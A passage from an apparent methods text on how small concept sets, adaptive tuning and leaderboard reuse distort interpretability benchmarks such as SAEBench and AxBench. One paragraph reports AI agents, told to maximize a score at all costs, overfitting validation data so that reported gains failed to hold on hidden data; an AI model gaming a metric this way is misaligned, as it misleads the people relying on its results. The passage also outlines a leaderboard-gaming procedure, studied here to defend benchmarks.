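A team seldom plans its 20 versions in advance. It looks at the results, changes something, and tests again on the same data. Overfitting that arises this way is called adaptive overfitting. It can do more harm than picking the best of a fixed list, because the team can combine several changes that each raised the score by chance.

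Suppose the team tries 20 small changes, one at a time, and keeps each one that raises the average score on its test concepts. None of the changes helps on average over all concepts, but each moves the score on any particular concept up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten test concepts, the average effect of one change has a standard error of 0.1 / √10, or 0.032. The team keeps about half the changes, and the expected gain per attempt is 0.4 × 0.032, where 0.4 is the average of a standard normal variable with its negative values set to zero. If the effects add up, 20 attempts raise the score by about 0.25, although the method is no better on new concepts. With 500 test concepts, the false gain would be about 0.04.

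Choosing only the best change would have raised the score by 1.87 × 0.032, or 0.06. No one in this example was dishonest, and a record of the work would look like steady progress.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a deliberate version of the same procedure as an attack on leaderboards, the public rankings in machine-learning competitions. The attacker needs no knowledge of the task:

1. Submit many random lists of yes/no answers.
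2. Keep the lists that score at least as well as guessing.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

The final list scores well on the leaderboard's test items but no better than chance on any others. After k submissions to a test with n items, the error can be on the order of √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for k entries fixed in advance. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) concludes that in this worst case, scores no longer indicate a model's quality once the number of attempts far exceeds the number of test items. With ten concepts, a team could pass that point within days.

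### Limiting what the test reveals

Each score gives the team some information about the particular concepts in the test. Several remedies for overfitting reduce this information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Applied to concepts, it would let a team develop its method on one set while an algorithm controls access to a second. For each version of the method, the algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, the team learns only that, and otherwise it receives the second set's average with random noise added.

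A team whose results generalize learns very little about the guarded set, so it can use the set many times. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of items in the set, provided the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of the number of items. These guarantees are of little use for very small sets. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across concepts, the averages of two random sets of ten will typically differ by about 0.13 by chance. The algorithm would have to accept differences of that size as "close", so it would miss much of the overfitting it is supposed to catch.

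Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a team cannot learn from tiny improvements. In the version they recommend for practice, the margin is the standard error of the paired difference, s / √n. For two methods with s = 0.3, the benchmark would publish only improvements above 0.095 on ten concepts, or 0.013 on 500.

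Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, and the rankings barely changed, so it does little harm to an honest contest. But useless changes can easily pass a threshold of one standard error by chance. In the example with 20 useless changes, about three would still pass, and the false gain on ten concepts would be about 0.15 instead of 0.25. Blum and Hardt describe their use of the significance test as primarily heuristic. The Ladder gives even less protection against a competitor with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore takes eight times as many items.

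Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an even stricter Ladder, in which the developer learns only whether a version beat the previous best. The possible sequences of feedback can then be counted. If the seventh improvement comes within 50 attempts, the first seven improvements could have been spaced in about 14 million ways, so the feedback could have led to at most that many different models. A standard inequality limits the chance that a given model scores far from its true average, and adding up these chances gives a margin of error that holds for all the models. The table applies their formula to smaller tests at 95% confidence, assuming scores between 0 and 1 and independent items.

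| Test items | Margin at first improvement | Margin at seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.53 | ±1.05 |
| 500 | ±0.08 | ±0.15 |
| 5,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.05 |

With ten concepts, the margin at the seventh improvement is wider than the whole scale, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any score. Actual errors will usually be much smaller than these worst-case limits, but limiting feedback can't make up for having too few concepts.

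### Held-out and renewed concepts

A simpler remedy is to use held-out concepts. If the team tests the finished method on them only once, the result has no adaptive bias, but the final test is smaller. For example, if a researcher has 60 independent concepts, uses 40 for development and holds out 20, the standard error of the final comparison is 0.067, compared with 0.039 for all 60. Testing on all 60 would be more precise, but after months of tuning, the method would already be fitted to those concepts.

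Held-out concepts also need to come from different families than the concepts used for tuning, since choices that happen to work for anger may also work for annoyance. Holding out whole families gives a harder test and supports a broader claim.

The hidden concepts become less useful once the result is public, because the next team will know which version did well on them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and, after each round, turning the one just used into a development set. Sources with thousands of entries, such as Atlas or automatic feature labels, can supply new concepts for years. Developers of a benchmark based on a short taxonomy such as GoEmotions can replace its sentences but will soon run out of new concepts.

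### What happened on other benchmarks

Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the test set of ImageNet, which contains 50,000 labelled photographs, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). In theory, years of such reuse should make a benchmark worthless. Benjamin Recht and his colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new images with the original procedure. Accuracy on the new images was 11% to 14% lower, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Most of the drop seems to have come from differences between the old and new images, not from adaptive overfitting.

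Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a larger-scale test of overfitting. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data, but their scores on a private part decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

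Two of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets. One had 90 public items, and the other had about 4,000, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated both competitions as outliers because their main question concerned ordinary competitions, but these two may be the most relevant cases in the study for concept benchmarks.

More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and chose the best twice, once on separate validation data and once on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, an image task with 60,000 examples, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase task with 4,076. The formulas predict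 this larger gain on the smaller dataset, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Both choices led to the same settings in almost half the runs on CIFAR-10 and about one in nine on MRPC, and in those runs choosing on the test set gained nothing.

The ranking of the eight models on each task hardly changed, and the winner was always the same. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if researchers admit to it and tune every model the same way. Equal tuning matters because if a paper tunes its new method on the test concepts but runs older methods at their default settings, only the new method's score is inflated. Their experiment also used random search, in which no attempt learns from the previous ones, so it did not test the adaptive tuning that is risky in theory. An earlier analysis, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), likewise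 found no harm from overfitted settings in about 60% of tuning runs.

Bertran and colleagues tested an adaptive process in which AI agents developed models for eight tasks, some with several hundred attempts, using feedback from validation sets that mostly held between 5,000 and 50,000 items. Scores on hidden data closely followed the validation scores, and agents that learned only whether they had improved did as well as those that saw exact scores. But when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. For several tasks, the researchers had also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels.

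They also exposed the false gains by giving a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, but not the validation data. The agent failed to match the validation score for every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but for only 6 of the other 64. A short description was usually enough to reproduce genuine improvements, but not gains from memorized examples. Researchers could test an explanation method similarly by giving an independent team a short description of it, without the settings found for each concept, and seeing whether the team can reproduce the result.

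Selective reporting has been a bigger problem. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena's policy let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that submitting several variants helps, even if the models are identical. A large test doesn't prevent this by itself, because companies can still publish the score that benefited most from chance.

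### Which case ten concepts resemble

A set of ten concepts is much closer to Kaggle's exceptions than to ImageNet. A benchmark with 400 sentences for each of ten concepts has 4,000 items, about as many as the competition based on seven people's brain recordings, but only ten of its cases are independent. The reassuring results come from tests with thousands of independent items. None of these studies measured overfitting to a small set of concepts, so the comparison is an inference, though the formulas support it.

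Concept benchmarks also lack some of the protection that Kaggle provides through a private test set and an organizer who scores everyone the same way. In interpretability research, the same team often designs the method, picks the concepts, tunes the settings and runs the competing methods. Readers usually can't tell how many versions the team tried.

The true bias may be well below the 0.18 calculated for 20 independent versions, because many methods have only a few settings and versions of one method tend to make similar errors. A team that tries three layers and chooses the best adds little bias.

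Ten concepts can also be enough when one method is much better. If A's lead averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.1 across concepts, the standard error is only 0.032, so the lead is clear. If two methods were equally good, the probability that either one would win on all ten concepts is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. This assumes that the concepts are independent and that the team fixed both methods before seeing the results. A lead of 0.05 on ten concepts, from a method tuned on the same ten, would be too small to distinguish from luck.

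## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The formulas for sampling error describe how far a score can stray from the truth, but on a real language model nobody knows the truth. If one SAE scores 0.02 higher than another, no one can look up which of them represents the model's concepts better. Researchers get around this by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, so that the correct difference is zero, by constructing artificial activations from features they chose, or by generating sentences from a grammar that fixes the labels.

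### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures of SAE quality and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Most researchers had previously compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct an activation from a few features. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, were slightly worse at reconstruction but the best at separating concepts.

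Five of the tests matter here:

- Sparse probing takes a labelled concept, such as whether a biography describes a doctor, and finds the few features whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a probe on those features alone and reports the accuracy.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe for a profession on biased data, for example with only male doctors and only women in the other jobs. It deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how far the probe's accuracy recovers on balanced data.
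- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most to the probe for one profession, and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to the probes for other professions.
- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a feature and then predict from the description which texts activate it.
- RAVEL, the test that moves Paris to Japan, averages the cause and isolation scores.

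These tests use small concept sets. Sparse probing uses 5 datasets, while SCR and TPP use 2 each. A later version of sparse probing, called sae-probes, uses 113.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of these evaluations. He ran each one five times on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 features and was trained on Gemma 2 2B, and changed only the random seed.

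Suppose the five scores have standard deviation s. If a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% limit is 2.78. The smallest reliable gap is therefore 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s. The table shows this gap for some of the tests.

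| Test | Datasets | Mean score | s | Reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 5 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 113 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 113 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 2 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 2 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

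With one feature per probe, the 113-dataset version can detect a gap about nine times smaller than the 5-dataset version can. For TPP, the smallest gap that can be detected reliably is larger than the SAE's entire score.

The number of datasets probably explains part of the ninefold difference. If every dataset contributed the same amount of independent noise, going from 5 to 113 would divide the noise by √(113/5), or about 4.8, and reduce the reliable gap from 0.035 to about 0.007. But sae-probes also changed the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, and chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of datasets.

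The larger set's advantage also varies. With five features per probe, the reliable gaps are 0.012 and 0.008. On an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, both one-feature tests had a standard deviation of 0.003, so the larger set brought no visible benefit. With five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

### What re-running leaves out

Re-running sparse probing with a new seed changes the random choices within the test, but the five datasets stay the same. The variation between runs therefore measures noise from seeds and excludes noise from the choice of concepts, so the standard error over concepts can be large even when five runs give nearly identical scores.

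RAVEL's overall score, for example, had a standard deviation of only 0.001 over the five runs, which gives a reliable gap of 0.004. But RAVEL has few concepts, and in its original results, switching from cities to verbs reversed the ranking of two methods. The difference between their scores changed by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 34 times the reliable gap. This comparison is only indicative because the two methods aren't SAEs, but repeating the test on cities could not have revealed the reversal.

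Some of RAVEL's stability also comes from averaging the cause and isolation scores, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If the two had varied independently, their mean would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual value was 0.001, so runs with a higher cause score must have had an isolation score lower by almost the same amount. Replacing more of the activation changes the country more often but also disturbs the language more often, so the average barely changes.

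Automated interpretability is an exception, because each run draws a new random sample of 1,000 features. Its standard deviation was 0.004, compared with 0.002 when Chanin kept the same features in every run. Sampling features therefore contributed about √(0.004² − 0.002²), or 0.0035. With ten features instead of 1,000, that contribution would be ten times as large, or 0.035. These estimates are rough because they use rounded numbers, and on three other SAEs the two standard deviations differed by 0.001 or less.

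### An artificial model with 16,384 features

Low noise doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. To check that, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, which he took from an artificial benchmark that he had helped to create. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations as follows:

1. They choose 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and adjust them to overlap less. Each direction is one feature.
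2. For each artificial activation, they draw which features are active, about 34 on average. Some features are common and others very rare, and certain features tend to occur together.
3. They arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and no two features with the same parent can be active at once.
4. They multiply each active direction by a random strength and add up the results.

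The researchers train an SAE on these sums without giving it the directions. They then pair its features with the true ones and measure how closely the directions in each pair agree, with 1 for a perfect match. They can also check whether each SAE feature is active on the same sums as its true counterpart.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite their poor reconstruction, as they had on real models. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time, reconstructed the activations better than other designs without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit the overlap between directions. This games the reconstruction score, though nobody intended it, and on a real model, where the true features are unknown, the better score would have looked like progress.

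For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and wrote artificial versions of three tests. One probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, and another to detect whether either of two features is. He then compared the SAEs' ranking on each test with their ranking by how well they matched the true features. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

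For sparse probing, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. At its usual setting of ten deleted features, TPP had a correlation of −0.03. SCR reached 0.65 at the same setting, but a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted features, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

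Sparse probing scores also reached a ceiling. With 16 features per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single-feature tasks, although the SAEs' match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Testing more concepts of the same difficulty would make these scores more precise, but it would not show which SAEs match the true features better.

Chanin drew a new set of tasks three times, so this part of the audit varies the concepts but not how many there are. Artificial features would make it easy to vary the number too. A researcher could rank the same SAEs on 10 features and on 500, repeat this many times, and count how often the rankings at each size are wrong.

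In a separate check on a real SAE, Chanin shuffled the directions that its features write back into the model, so that each feature was active at the right times but had the wrong effect. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The first two tests depend only on when features are active, so they can't detect this kind of damage.

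### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

Chanin also saved SAEs at intervals during training and scored every snapshot. A sound measure of quality should rise as training proceeds, and most measures did for four SAEs of clearly different designs. TPP rose when the test deleted ten or fewer features but fell for all four SAEs when it deleted 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four at its usual setting of ten deleted features, and for all four at 50 or more.

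An SAE's score could fall during training even if the test is good, because training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and the SAE could become worse at separating professions as a result. But SCR and TPP also performed badly on the artificial data, where their scores could be compared with the truth. Part of the problem may be that each test uses only two datasets, though Chanin did not try either test with more.

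Researchers usually need to compare SAEs that differ only slightly. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. For every measure, he split the variation in scores into parts due to the variant, the starting point, and fluctuations between snapshots. In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

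Only 7 of the 34 measures passed that threshold: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one feature and with five, and RAVEL's overall score. The average correlation between different measures' rankings also fell, from 0.44 on the four very different SAEs to 0.08 on the similar ones.

Nine of the 34 measures ranked a different variant first for each of the three starting points. Random choice among the four variants would produce this result with probability (4 × 3 × 2) / 4³, or 0.375, so we would expect it from about 13 measures by chance. Chanin therefore treats the nine as an illustration rather than as extra evidence.

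It is also possible that the four variants are about equally good, in which case a sound measure shouldn't separate them. The reconstruction measures ranked the variants in the same order every time, but reconstruction doesn't predict the other qualities well. The safest conclusion is that most of these tests can't detect the small differences between SAEs that papers proposing a new design usually depend on.

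### Steering one concept and moving others

The tests so far mostly judge one concept at a time. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, labelled every sentence for four concepts at once. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar that sets each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could also set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, anywhere from 0 to 1.

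Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. The features looked separate when judged by correlation, because most predicted only one concept, though each concept was usually spread over about ten features. The researchers therefore expected that steering a feature would change only its own concept.

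To test this, they picked the feature most correlated with each value, set it to five times its highest activation, and measured the effect on every value. The measure was the change in log-odds according to a probe on the model's last layer. The following numbers are invented and cover only three values:

| Feature steered | Past tense | Passive voice | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
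| Passive voice | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Science | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own value by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts, ignoring signs. For the past-tense feature, it is 2.0 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 1.3. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the other entries in the column, which are the effects of other concepts' features on past tense. This gives 2.0 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 4. Other features hardly affect past tense, but the past-tense feature affects other concepts quite strongly. Both scores can exceed 1 because the denominator excludes the intended effect. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to the same size as the intended effect.

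These are the actual scores for Gemma, with the best single feature or value in brackets. The sparse shift SAE trains on differences between pairs of activations instead of on single activations.

| SAE | Correlation in the data | Independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
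| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every average is below 1. Results for Pythia were similar, with average selectivity between 0.29 and 0.84. A feature with a selectivity of 0.25 has side effects that total four times its intended effect. When the target is a tense, nine values belong to other concepts, so the side effect on each would average a little under half of the intended effect. Stronger correlations in the training sentences did not consistently lower selectivity.

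The total also depends on the size of the concept set. If a test added more concepts and each moved as much as the existing ones, selectivity would fall even though the feature hadn't changed. Researchers should therefore compare selectivity scores only across identical concept sets, or divide the side effects by the number of other values.

The side effects come from individual features, each of which changes several concepts by itself, rather than from collisions between features. When the researchers steered two features at once, the change was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each alone, with an R² of at least 0.98.

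Testing one concept at a time can't detect this because it records only the diagonal of the table. A researcher who steers towards past tense and grades only the tense would see only the 2.0. AxBench's judge also rates relevance and fluency, but a relevant, fluent answer could switch to the passive voice and still get full marks. Detecting the change requires labels for both concepts on the same outputs. K concepts form K × (K − 1) ordered pairs to check, or 2,450 for 50 concepts, though a benchmark could score a random sample of pairs.

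These scores may not show how often steering fails in general. Steering at five times the highest activation is a strong intervention, and weaker steering might achieve the same gain with fewer side effects. The feature that best detects a concept may also be a poor choice for producing it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between features that detect concepts and features that produce them, and they also tested features chosen by their influence on the output. Some side effects may also reflect what the model has learned about language. Scientific prose often uses the passive voice, so steering towards science could reasonably produce more passives, just as changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent.

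### Describing functions with a known rule

Methods that produce descriptions need a different kind of known answer. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to provide one, with more than 2,000 small functions, each paired with a correct description. A method could query a function with any inputs and had to describe its rule. Half of the functions process numbers and most of the others process strings of letters, but some concern concepts. For 140 of these, the language model Vicuna-13B received a hidden topic, such as plants and botany, and rated how strongly each input word was associated with it.

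Schwettmann and colleagues used a language model in place of the function, so they checked its answers. On average, the model gave a rating of 0.85 to words that people had listed for a topic and 0.08 to words listed for other topics. The known answer was therefore fairly reliable, though not perfect.

Other functions apply a relation with an exception, such as returning a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. The best system tested, a language model that planned its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture the general rule and miss local details. The models date from 2023, so the failure rate is mainly of historical interest.

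To score each description, a second language model read it and chose which of three input-output pairs fitted it. As with hard negatives for a probe, the choice of wrong options determines how much detail a description needs. Suppose the function maps countries to capitals and the options are Germany to Berlin, Germany to Europe, and ruby to red. The vague description "something about the geography of countries" rules out ruby to red, but the model has to guess between the other two. If both wrong options came from unrelated functions, the same description would be enough to pick the right pair every time.

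FIND gives the describer no activations, so it tests whether a method can infer a rule from behaviour. A good score would not show that the method can read what a model represents internally.

### When the concept list is incomplete

An artificial task can also show what happens when the concept list is wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built such tasks for concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an input and then use only those predictions to choose a label. A person can correct a wrong concept prediction, and the label changes accordingly. These models learn their concepts from the start, unlike the language models that explanation methods examine after training.

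In one task, a model sorts pictures of robots into two fictional types. The researchers wrote the rule that links body parts to types, so they know exactly which concepts matter. They compared the correct list of concepts with four others, including one that annotators might write after seeing only part of the data. This list replaces the general concept of foot shape with the six kinds of foot, out of ten, that appear in the training pictures.

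A standard neural network without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly. With the correct list, the basic concept bottleneck model reached 92.0% after a person had, in effect, corrected every concept. With the annotators' list, it reached only 85.7%. The loss came almost entirely from the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar kind of foot. The model classified 77% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Three more elaborate designs couldn't make up for the missing concept either.

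For the other three lists, a program labelled the concepts and sometimes chose them too. On these lists, correcting the concepts usually made the models less accurate. For the basic model with automatic labels, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's graded predictions with its own yes/no answers, without correcting any of them. The models had been using extra information in the exact size of each prediction. A concept can therefore have a sensible name and contribute to accurate labels even though the model relies on something else.

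In another task, a model checks Sudoku boards against 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. If each rule has an independent 1% chance of error, about 24% of boards have at least one error. At 3%, this rises to 56%. Average accuracy would fall only from 0.99 to 0.97, a difference most readers of a benchmark would ignore. An average can therefore badly understate the effect of errors in any use that needs every concept to be right at once.

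### Do the results carry over?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their artificial data provide a minimum standard. SAEs depend on the common assumption that language models represent concepts as directions. The artificial data are built to satisfy this assumption, so an SAE that fails on them has little chance of working on a real model. By this argument, failures count for more than successes, since a real model may represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures. But the argument also assumes that the artificial data are no harder than a real model's in other respects, such as how much the directions overlap, and nobody can fully check this.

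They also claim that their results transfer, because the benchmark reproduces several known findings about SAEs on language models, including the strong performance of Matryoshka SAEs. This supports the claim, but the findings were already public, and the benchmark includes hierarchy and correlation partly because earlier work had linked them to SAE failures. A new prediction from the artificial data, later confirmed on a language model, would be more convincing.

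Conclusions can also depend on details of the artificial data. Chanin repeated his tests on three variants of the data, in which features were active more often, less often, or with more variable strength. Across the original and the variants, sparse probing's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.58 to 1.00 on single-feature tasks, while SCR's ranged from 0.13 to 0.64. Each variant had only nine SAEs, including deliberately damaged ones, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the case for sparse probing is stronger because its correlation was substantial in all four settings.

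The experiments by Mueller and colleagues are closer to ordinary use, since the activations come from real language models and only the sentences are artificial. SAEs trained on a large body of natural text found the four concepts about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. However, all the test sentences came from the grammar, in which a word such as "dragon" can reveal the domain. Such words are less reliable clues in natural text. Four concepts are also too few to estimate how often steering has side effects in general.

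Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that a finding should carry over to a real task when that task shares the mechanism that produced the finding. They saw the same loss of accuracy after corrections on two real datasets, which supports their explanation. By this criterion, a test that ignores the direction a feature writes will miss errors in that direction on any model, and a test that grades only one concept will miss changes in the others. Artificial features can't show how many concepts a benchmark needs, because that depends on how much the gap between two methods varies across real concepts such as joy, past tense and deception.

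## Re-scoring published results on other concepts

Several groups have re-run AxBench with other concepts, other labels or only part of its list, and their published results give some idea of how much the gap between two methods can vary on real concepts. AxBench's most disputed result is for SAE steering, which scored 0.191 out of 2 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.140 at layer 31, while prompting scored 1.075 and 1.072. Two later papers report much better scores for SAEs, and both changed which concepts counted.

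### Keeping the features that steer

A feature that responds to a concept in the text a model reads may do little to make the model write about that concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) strongly amplified a feature that is active on the word "primary", and the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" in a later layer did get the model to write sentences about hair.

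They measure this ability with an output score, which they calculate as follows:

1. They list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, according to the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into predictions.
2. They amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience,".
3. Among the 20 tokens, they find the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. Its probability is p and its rank in a vocabulary of V tokens is r.
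4. The score is (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without the amplification.

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token. A score of 0.1 therefore means that amplifying the feature gave one of its own tokens roughly a 10% chance of coming next. The calculation doesn't need labelled examples or an LLM judge.

Arad and colleagues then took AxBench's 1,000 concept-feature pairs for Gemma 2 9B, 500 from each of two layers, and dropped those whose features had low output scores. The table compares their results with AxBench's published scores. ReFT-r1 is the method introduced with AxBench, and LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights.

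| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, re-run on all pairs | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

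The strictest filter brings the SAE to about three times its published score, but part of that gain came from re-running the experiment. At layer 31, the re-run alone, with no pairs removed, raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, which is three-quarters of the total improvement. At layer 20, it accounts for a little under a third. Arad and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have differed from AxBench's, or that scores from an LLM judge are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas AxBench used a GPT-4o model.

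The order in which the ratings are combined may also matter. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each output, then averages over outputs. Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over a concept's five outputs before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one output contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and is rated 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Another follows the instruction but omits the concept, and is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's order gives both outputs 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's order, so it favours the re-run SAEs over the published rivals by an unknown amount.

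An increase of 0.247 is large for a repeat of the same test. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of LoRA on the same two concept lists and got 0.578 and 0.549, each within about 0.03 of the published score.

The filter's own contribution is also uneven. At layer 20, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average, so the features removed at that step had steered better on average than those kept. Raising it again to 0.1 produced most of the gain. These changes could be due to chance if few pairs remained, but Arad and colleagues do not state how many did. In their separate sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%.

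The SAE's score covers only the retained concepts, while the figures for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting are AxBench's averages over all 500. No rival method was re-scored on the retained concepts.

### Relabelling the features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels were also at fault. They replaced AxBench's concepts with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users label their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every SAE feature and every tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted which posts carried the tag. They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

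They did this for eleven forums, from cooking to law, at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, and scored the steered outputs by AxBench's rules. SAE steering came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA on several forums, but prompting still did better.

Unlike Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen re-scored one rival method, prompting. They prompted the model to write about the same tags in response to the same instructions, and prompting also scored clearly higher than it had on the original labels. They think the model may understand the simpler labels better. They did not re-score LoRA, which might also have improved with the simpler labels, but used AxBench's published average for it. Matching that average is therefore weak evidence that SAEs steer as well as LoRA.

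The tags in their examples include "China", "alcohol", "dinosaur" and "formula-1", while one of the AxBench concepts is "specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases or contexts". A judge can easily tell whether an answer mentions dinosaurs, but would struggle to say whether a place name is related closely enough to a legal context.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels cannot fully explain the results. The judge sees the label only when it rates the concept's presence, and on that rating the gap between the SAE and prompting mostly closed. They argue that if the judge had simply become more lenient, both methods should have gained by similar amounts. This is reasonable, but the maximum rating is 2. If prompting already scores near 2, it has little room to improve on an easier list, so the gap can shrink even if the SAE has not become better at steering.

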